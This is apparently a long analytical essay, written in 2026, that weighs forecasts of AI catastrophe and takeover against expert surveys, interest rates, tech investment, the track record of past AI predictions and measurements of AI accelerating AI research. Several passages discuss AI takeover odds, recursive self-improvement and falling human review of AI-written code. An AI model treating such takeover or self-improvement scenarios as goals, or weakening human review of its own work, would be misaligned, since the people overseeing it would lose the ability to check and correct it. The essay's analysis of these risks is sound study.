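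In May and June, the panel considered catastrophes that AI directly causes and that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

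| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

So the experts see speed as a danger, and many explained that it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. This is a problem for accelerationists, whose case depends on faster progress adding little risk.

The panel also estimated the chance that by 2050 AI would cause a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore generally think AI could cause serious harm. If those who gave such low odds of extinction in 2022 were typical, superforecasters doubt that a disaster would grow until it killed everyone.

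The public was less likely to expect the smaller disaster but gloomier about AI overall. Only 42% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters. In a separate poll, about two thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with a 35% chance of a disaster that kills 50 people, unless respondents call a risk of a few per cent "moderate", which cannot be determined from polls that offer words instead of numbers.

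### Economists expect ordinary growth

From October 2025 to February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that the economists assigned a 61% probability to scenarios with large advances in AI by 2030, but their median forecast for US economic growth was only 2.5% a year. The working paper of the same name also found a median of 2.5% among employees of AI companies. Official and private forecasters typically expect growth of about 2% a year over the next several years.

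The economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI in 2030 can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people. Their median forecast for growth in that scenario was 3.5% a year, no faster than in the 1990s. For 2050, their 80% range ran from 1% to 7%. Clark's projection implies growth of 9 to 10% a year, which is above that range, and explosive growth is much further above it.

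The economists' explanations included slow adoption, an ageing population, and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres. These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030, but they are less convincing for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to put the robots to work. Some economists objected that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%, though that record comes entirely from economies without such robots.

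### Interest rates

Investors who expect either explosive growth or extinction have less reason to save. If they will be much richer later, an extra dollar then is worth less to them than a dollar now, and if they will be dead, it is worth nothing. They would rather spend now, so borrowers must offer higher interest to attract their money. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* to test what markets expect. In simplified form,

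real interest rate = impatience + *c* × growth + yearly risk of extinction,

where the real rate is the rate after inflation and *c* is the coefficient of relative risk aversion from Jones's models. If impatience is 1%, *c* is 1, growth is 1.7% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 2.7%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

The rate on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was 2.7% in May 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Investors as a group are therefore not confident that either extreme is near.

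But they could still think one of them quite possible. Suppose there is a probability *p* that within 30 years a dollar will be nearly worthless to its owner, who will be either dead or extremely rich. A bond that pays out in 30 years is then worth only about 1 − *p* times as much today, and its yearly interest rate must be higher to make up for this:

(1 + extra rate)^30 = 1/(1 − *p*).

| Probability within 30 years | Extra interest, percentage points a year |
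|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.4 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 8.0 |

Government borrowing, inflation risk and an ageing population also move long-term rates, so nobody could detect an extra 0.4 percentage points. The median AI researcher's 5% risk of extinction over 100 years would add only about 0.05 points. Interest rates can still be used to reject much bolder claims. If investors thought there was an even chance that money would be worthless within three years, three-year rates would be about 26 points higher. Christiano's estimate of even odds was for a takeover, which some people might survive, but few investors can be expecting anything like it.

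Wachter and Wachter reach a similar result with a fuller model, in which growth comes in rare booms that may not arrive. Expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, yet with a risk aversion of 3 the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Safe bonds stay attractive because they protect investors if the booms fail to come. Without any AI, the same model gives a rate of 3.6%, which is almost a point above the actual bond yield, an error larger than the rise it predicts from AI.

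People who expected AI to take their jobs might save more, since they would have to live on what they own. That would push interest rates down and hide an approaching transformation.

Another test is how bond yields react to AI news. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bonds around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and found that long-term yields typically fell. Yields should have risen if the releases made investors think that explosive growth or extinction was more likely. But there were few releases, other news arrived in the same weeks, and investors may have expected even more from some of the models.

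Markets probably measure fear of extinction less well than hope of rapid growth. Investors who expect a boom can buy shares in AI companies and profit if it comes. Those who expect extinction can bet that interest rates will rise, but they gain only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. They could instead borrow and spend now, but lenders limit how much they can borrow, and they would be left with the debts if the world survived.

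### What technology companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter also draw conclusions from investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and about $380 billion in 2025. Forecasts put the total at $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They assume that the companies expect at least to break even, and calculate how much more productive AI must have become to justify the spending:

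1. About a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year. If $155 billion just covered this in 2022, the companies owned equipment worth $620 billion.
2. In the model, the best amount of equipment is proportional to productivity. If productivity rises to *X* times its old level, the companies want $620 billion × *X*.
3. In the first year they replace a quarter of the old stock and buy the additional equipment. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. The total is $620 billion × (1.75*X* − 0.75).
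4. Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, so *X* is about 2.7.

Three quarters of that $2,452 billion had not been spent by the end of 2025. If the companies spent no more in 2026 and 2027 than in 2025, *X* would be only about 1.7. But some of the $155 billion went on things like Amazon's warehouses, and Wachter and Wachter note that a smaller starting stock of AI equipment would make the boom larger.

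A 2.7-fold rise in productivity is less revolutionary than it sounds, because AI made up only about 3% of the economy before the boom. Wachter and Wachter therefore add possible further booms of the same size in 2029 and 2030, and call the case in which both occur the "singularity".

| Further booms | Assumed probability | Addition to output by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
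| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the first row follows from the spending. Wachter and Wachter set the probabilities by giving each further boom a 50% chance, to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the 25% is not the market's estimate of the chance of a singularity. Even in that scenario, AI adds about 8% a year to output on average, well below the 20% growth that Nordhaus required. The 5% in the first row is still about seven times Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain over a decade.

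The calculation also shows only what managers believe, which may be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers turned out to need. Each AI company may also be spending as if it will win most of the market, though only one can. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge both problems and add that cautious managers could instead be investing too little.

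The managers' beliefs mostly concern the next few years. Servers and chips last about four years, so the companies need enough customers in the late 2020s to recover the cost of this equipment. A manager who expected a disaster in 2040, or nothing remarkable, could sensibly make the same investment.

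## Past predictions compared with what happened

The accuracy of earlier forecasts is one guide to how much weight the beliefs of researchers, forecasters and investors deserve. The same scoring rule can apply to optimists, pessimists and sceptics. A prediction is right if the event happened by the date given, in the ordinary meaning of the words. A near miss counts as a miss, and a prediction without a date is not scored.

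### Dates that have passed and dates still open

These dates have passed:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, after 1945 | Another calamity almost at once | Wrong |
| Turing, 1950 | By about 2000, a computer passes for human with 30% of judges | Wrong |
| Von Foerster, 1960 | Infinite population in November 2026 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | Did not happen |
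| Kurzweil, 1980s | A computer beats the world chess champion by 1998 | Right, in 1997 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers with human-level intelligence by 2010 | Wrong, though the hardware arrived |

By his own estimates, Moravec was right about how fast hardware would improve. The fastest supercomputer of 2010 ran at about 2.5 quadrillion operations a second, 25 times his later, higher estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody had a program that could make it think like a person. Between 1988 and 1998, he had moved his forecast for human-level AI from 2010 to 2040.

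The failed predictions of Good and Moravec are weaker evidence against today's forecasts than they look. As long as no machine of the kind they described exists, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, and only forecasts with future dates can still come true. The failures do show that brilliant people who knew the field could be wrong by decades.

These dates are still open:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Open until |
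|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2026 | About a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year | November 2027 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | 2029 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 2030 |
| Modis, 2021 | The next major milestone around 2033 | About 2033 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | 2045 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI by 2040, far beyond it by 2050 | 2040 and 2050 |
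| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | People still wondering in 2100 whether the singularity is near | 2100 |

Vinge has already been right about one end of his range, since superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005.

Sceptics have often avoided dates. Pinker said in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". That is a claim about the evidence, so it can't be scored as a prediction, though it is harder to defend now that AI does some of the research on AI. Allen and Greaves did give a date, which is still 74 years away, but their claim that scientists would have to understand the mind first has already proved wrong.

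When Modis remarked that milestones were missing, he was describing the past, so his remark tests Kurzweil's exponential trend but not Modis's own S-curve. If historians decide that the AI advances of 2026 were the next milestone, it arrived about seven years earlier than Modis expected and 18 years later than the exponential trend implied.

The roboticist Brooks (2019) set a better example for sceptics by dating his predictions and promising to review them in public every New Year's Day. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* reviews the predictions he had published a year earlier about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, with dates as far ahead as 2050.

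### Kurzweil's own marks and other people's

Kurzweil has given critics more predictions to check than any other forecaster of the singularity. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in hundreds of short statements. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

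Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a more independent judgement. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the same material into 172 statements, and nine volunteers marked them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group did the same on Youtopia, a website for volunteers. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements of 105 statements.

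| Year predicted | Judge | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% (and 12% partly correct) |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Near misses explain only a small part of the gap. Kurzweil's 12 "essentially correct" predictions are ones he expected to come true within a year or two. For example, he predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and IBM planned to start running one in 2012. Without these 12, his score falls to 78%, still far above 42%.

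Most of the gap seems to come from how generously people read the predictions. Kurzweil marked as correct his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. His evidence included music players clipped to blouses, as well as jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He also marked as correct his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, counting cameras and music players as portable computers. However, he noted that the original passage was about devices that make phone calls and give access to the web.

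He graded his economic prediction just as generously. He had predicted "continuous economic expansion and prosperity" in the ten years to 2009, "despite occasional corrections", and he marked this correct after the deepest recession since the 1930s. By his figures, output did grow in every year but the last, but "correction" is too mild a word for a recession in which people lost their homes.

The volunteers may have erred in the other direction, because new products can spread before most people have heard of them. Kurzweil recalled that in November 2009 some observers thought accurate speech recognition on a phone was still far off, and that a month later the most popular free iPhone app was one for speech recognition. The score also depends on whether judges count related predictions separately. If one failed prediction makes three others impossible, they could record four failures or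 one.

None of these percentages measures foresight, because some statements were far easier to get right than others. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the later volunteers to ignore how trivial a statement was. They rated the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue as the most accurate. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, but there is no obvious way to calculate the score expected by chance on a mixture of easy and hard statements.

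Five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were false according to every volunteer who judged them, and all five were about lifelike virtual presence or touch. He did better on software. One reader of the first assessment noted that real-time captions and translation apps, which Kurzweil had predicted for 2019, became usable only a few years before 2020, and that nobody could have foreseen them in 1999 just by extending the translation methods of the time.

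Some readers wondered whether he was wrong only about the timing. If his predictions come true ten years late, most of those for 2019 should be true by 2029, or by 2039 if change takes twice as long as he thinks. Scoring the old lists again would distinguish these possibilities, provided the judges checked why each prediction came true. For example, two of his failed predictions for 2019, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, came true in 2020 because of a pandemic.

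Kurzweil has already suggested how to judge his best-known open prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film he made, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that he would then lose his bet with Kapor, but argues that his view of the future would still have been essentially correct, because his critics expected the wait to last centuries. This is a fair way to compare two views of the future, but a poor way to score a predicted date unless the forecaster states the margin of error beforehand and gives opponents the same allowance.

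### What Kurzweil conceded about productivity

Kurzweil's predictions about the economy have been less accurate than his predictions about computers. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, revisits a passage in his 2001 essay where he claimed that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year and that recessions would probably be shallow and short. From 2002 to 2024, growth passed 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. He left the passage out of later reprints.

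In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Ray Kurzweil conceded that productivity growth "as traditionally measured has actually slowed" since the internet revolution of the 1990s, and called this one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade. He explained it by arguing that national accounts leave out most of the value of free digital products. He valued the time Americans spend on social media at over $1 trillion a year, while the advertising that funds these platforms added only about $36 billion to official output.

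Even if that figure is right, the forecast was still wrong. A trillion dollars was about 5% of American output in 2019. If all of that value had appeared over the previous 15 years, it would have added roughly 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, far too little to raise it from about 2% to 3.5%.

### Do experts do any better?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, and labelled 62 as coming from experts and 33 from others.

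The experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) expected AI to arrive 16 to 25 years after they made the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no special skill. They also found little support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

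AI Impacts later reported that the comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a spreadsheet error, in which a column recording how people had reached their predictions was read as recording who they were. If so, these data do not support the finding that experts did no better. Even without the error, similar patterns in the two groups' predictions would not prove equal accuracy, because most of the predicted dates had not yet passed. The wide disagreement among predictions does not depend on the misread column, and it still counts against their reliability, since two dates fifty years apart cannot both be right.

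Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason for distrusting experts' predictions about AI. People learn to forecast well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts when the first human-level AI will arrive gets no such feedback. Engineers can estimate how long a large routine project will take, but nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come, such as the one needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved for more than 150 years. Forecasts based on computing power assume that AI requires only routine work.

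In a follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five famous predictions in detail. They rated the sceptical philosopher Hubert Dreyfus highly for arguing in the 1960s that AI researchers were badly underestimating the difficulties. They thought Kurzweil was a good forecaster but a very inaccurate judge of his own forecasts.

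### Detailed forecasts of the 2020s

Recent forecasters have made their predictions easier to check. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described how AI might take over AI research during 2027, which they considered the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. Several of them graded the first part of the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

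OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted. But scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario predicted 85%. Respondents to the 2025 survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse also overestimated progress on this test, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual score was 81%, and underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

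Even precise forecasts can be scored in different ways. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the score from 65% to at least 75%, largely because nearly half the predictions were about computing power. The length of programming task that AI can handle grew slightly faster than in a typical run of the group's model, but at only 66% of the speed shown in the group's published graph, which contained a mistake.

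By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. It also acknowledged that two predictions had clearly failed. China had not merged its leading AI projects and given priority to acquiring chips, and the results of the survey chosen to measure public concern about AI had hardly changed.

The forecasters also moved their own dates later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, thought AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. It is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but the April 2025 version is the one to score, because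 a group that has made several forecasts can later point to whichever was closest.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions: three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. "On track" is a generous grade because those predictions could still fail.

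The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Fewer than half were fully right, even though the forecasters were informed, chose their own questions and looked only a year ahead.

### Luck, caution and famous survivors

Forecasters can score well by making cautious predictions. The programmer Dan Luu compared several futurists and found that the economist Bryan Caplan had a perfect record, mainly because he made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made bad ones. Someone who predicted every year since 1965 that no ultraintelligent machine would appear in the next twelve months would have been correct about sixty times in a row, but that record would not help predict when one will appear.

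If someone gets eight out of ten independent forecasts right, their long-run success rate could plausibly be anything from 44% to 97%. Kurzweil's forecasts are not independent, because many of them follow from the single assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper, so even a hundred of them may amount to very few separate tests. His successes are good evidence for that trend and for his understanding of it, but much weaker evidence for his prediction of a singularity in 2045, which depends on claims about intelligence that his earlier predictions never tested.

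A lucky prediction can look skilful once it becomes famous. Suppose that 95 people, as many as in Armstrong and Sotala's database, each pick a year at random from a fifty-year period. About nine or ten of them would be within two years of the right one. If human-level AI arrives around 2029, people will remember that Kurzweil predicted it thirty years earlier and forget most of those who were just as confident about other years. His prediction would still deserve more credit than a lucky guess, since he published a method and kept to the date, but getting the date right would not be enough to prove that the method was sound.

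*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Christiano's warning of a possible takeover within six to twelve months. A year without a takeover is the most likely result even if his estimate of 10% is right, though many people will count it as a false alarm. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true risk for the year was 10% or 0.1%. After a year without a takeover, they should still give the higher figure a 47% chance of being correct. A forecast of even odds over three years is easier to test. Compared with a rival forecast of almost no risk, its chance of being correct would fall from 50% to about 33% after three years without a takeover. The record of extinction predictions can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success.

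## Experiments and company records on AI speeding up AI research

Most forecasts of a singularity assume that AI speeds up the development of better AI, and researchers can already test this assumption. Much of the work of developing AI is programming, and the most careful early experiment found that AI slowed programmers down.

### METR's trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, taking about two hours each, in large open-source projects where they had worked for five years on average. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, while economics experts predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Tasks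 took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had shortened them by 20%.

Becker and colleagues found several likely causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the code was old and complicated, with unwritten rules that were not available to the AI. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They may also have kept using AI where it didn't help because they were too optimistic about it.

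The paper acknowledges that these results may not apply to new projects or better AI. The trial was also small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The finding that has held up best is that people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up. This matters because AI companies often measure AI's effect by asking their own staff.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but in both groups the margin of error includes no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some of the keenest AI users stayed away. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they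 had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not say how long the task had taken.

Surveys avoid this difficulty but rely on people's own estimates. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent said AI had made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

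### Choosing experiments

AI researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. In each attempt, a human expert or an AI model proposed experiments in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 programmed and ran them, using a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The eight tasks covered work such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and they were new, so nobody could look up the answers. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task, and the best expert attempt was the standard.

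If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model counts as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

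Final scores have not accelerated in the same way, doubling about every 15 months throughout relative to the experts' scores. Both results can be true because each task gets harder as the easy improvements run out. If the last 20 hours of an expert's attempt add very little to the score, a model that does only slightly better overall can match the expert in half the time. The efficiency figure is therefore more relevant to a laboratory short of computing time than to one short of good ideas.

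Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the models' submissions. They had an AI model classify 540 of them, and found that all tuned, combined or modified existing methods and none contained a newly invented component. The human experts did not invent anything either. The best experts were better than the models at telling real improvements from chance. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

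Every TasteVal task has a clear score and quick feedback, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. The second comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. With only four tasks, the fall could also be due to chance. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on.

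### Writing code and finishing software

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average rose from 21 pull requests per active developer to 44.

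AI may not have caused all of this, because other things at the company changed in the same months. He and colleagues' preferred method, comparing each developer with coworkers in the same month, gives an estimated 46% increase in output from AI. Two other statistical methods put the average gain at only 14% to 18%, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The gain was concentrated in newer code. In code collections started before 2022, it was about 12% and could have been due to chance, which fits METR's finding that AI helped least in old and complicated projects.

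The typical change nearly doubled in size, so the developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat. But AI reviewers took over much of the checking from people. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%.

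Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the path to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, gives the increases in projects and releases:

| Stage | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Coding activity | up to 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |
| Total use of apps in four marketplaces | none |

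Before software is released, people have to decide what to build, check that it works and integrate it with other software. AI sped up writing code the most, so these other steps limited the overall gain. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, meaning that one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simple model with this elasticity, if AI does half of the work and becomes infinitely productive at it, output rises by only 26%. The limit would be higher if AI also took over the checking, as it had begun to at He and colleagues' company. Some of the extra code may also be worth less than what people would have written anyway, and people have limited time to use new apps.

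An AI laboratory does not have this last problem, because it can use a better training method without persuading anyone else to install it. It still has to test the method, which takes computing power and judgement. The shift away from human checking may be happening in AI research too. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests, and people typically reviewed these less often than the rest. But the difference in review disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may be due to a few very active people.

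### What the laboratories report

In the published text of remarks to the IMF, Clark said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and that in the second quarter the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI had increased their output about fourfold, which Anthropic suspected was also somewhat too high.

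METR's first trial showed that staff estimates are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and a poorly framed question.

It is also unclear how much researchers' productivity gains speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower guess, that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. On that view, a true fourfold gain would nearly double the pace of progress, while on Anthropic's view it would make little difference.

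Anthropic says that in August AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision. This figure describes how people and AI divide the work. If AI did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go about 35% faster. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, if the 26% was the easy part.

Anthropic had a group of AI agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. Their method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

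OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less time than people worked. An agent's day is not comparable to a person's because running time does not measure how much the agent achieves. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly.

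In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, although Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

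Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI to keep a steady pace. Or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something looser by "self-improvement" than a measurable acceleration.

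### A loop or more computing power

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at the company from August to October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Including other developers' models in the benchmark analysis lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4 times.

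METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. A tenfold increase in code has gone along with roughly a doubling of progress. There is a similar gap between coding activity and releases in Demirer and colleagues' data.

AI progress has sped up before for reasons other than AI speeding up research. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration on its index of AI capabilities to April 2024, before programmers had capable coding agents. It roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspected that a later jump in capabilities, with Anthropic's Mythos model, might have come from an unusually large increase in training computing power. According to Globaia,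 METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the speed-up it measured.

AI is therefore probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but that is not enough for a self-sustaining loop. Suppose better AI doubles the pace of progress once. Measuring that doubling would not show whether there is a loop. Without a loop, the pace stays at twice its old level as long as the company keeps adding computing power as before. In a loop, the models this faster research produces raise the pace again, to three or four times the old level, even if the company buys no more chips.

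A company could test for a feedback loop by holding a research group's computing power constant for several months and comparing how fast training methods improve with help from the newest model and with help from an older one. The published records instead compare periods in which both the models and the supply of chips changed.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are scarce. On 7 August it restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and computing power for models of that class fell by 59% the following week. Researchers quickly shifted chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If researchers have more experiments waiting than they can run, adding AI workers will help less than choosing experiments better, which is the skill TasteVal measures.

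Jaffe and Sherburn applied their result to Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which the gain from AI was about 9% per point of capability, short of the 15% needed for a self-sustaining loop. The 9% figure excluded the gain from choosing better experiments. On TasteVal, better choices increase what a given amount of computing power can achieve by about 15% per point. With this effect added, the loop in a fully automated laboratory would be self-sustaining under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible.

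If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions. It would not sustain itself under any of them if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The calculation also assumes that progress on eight tasks, each run on a single chip, carries over to research on the largest models.

### What the companies choose to show

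Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying, plausibly, that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR took no payment and was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but nobody outside can check how it reached those conclusions from the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes from the assessment that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Readers have to take the absence of bottlenecks largely on trust, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

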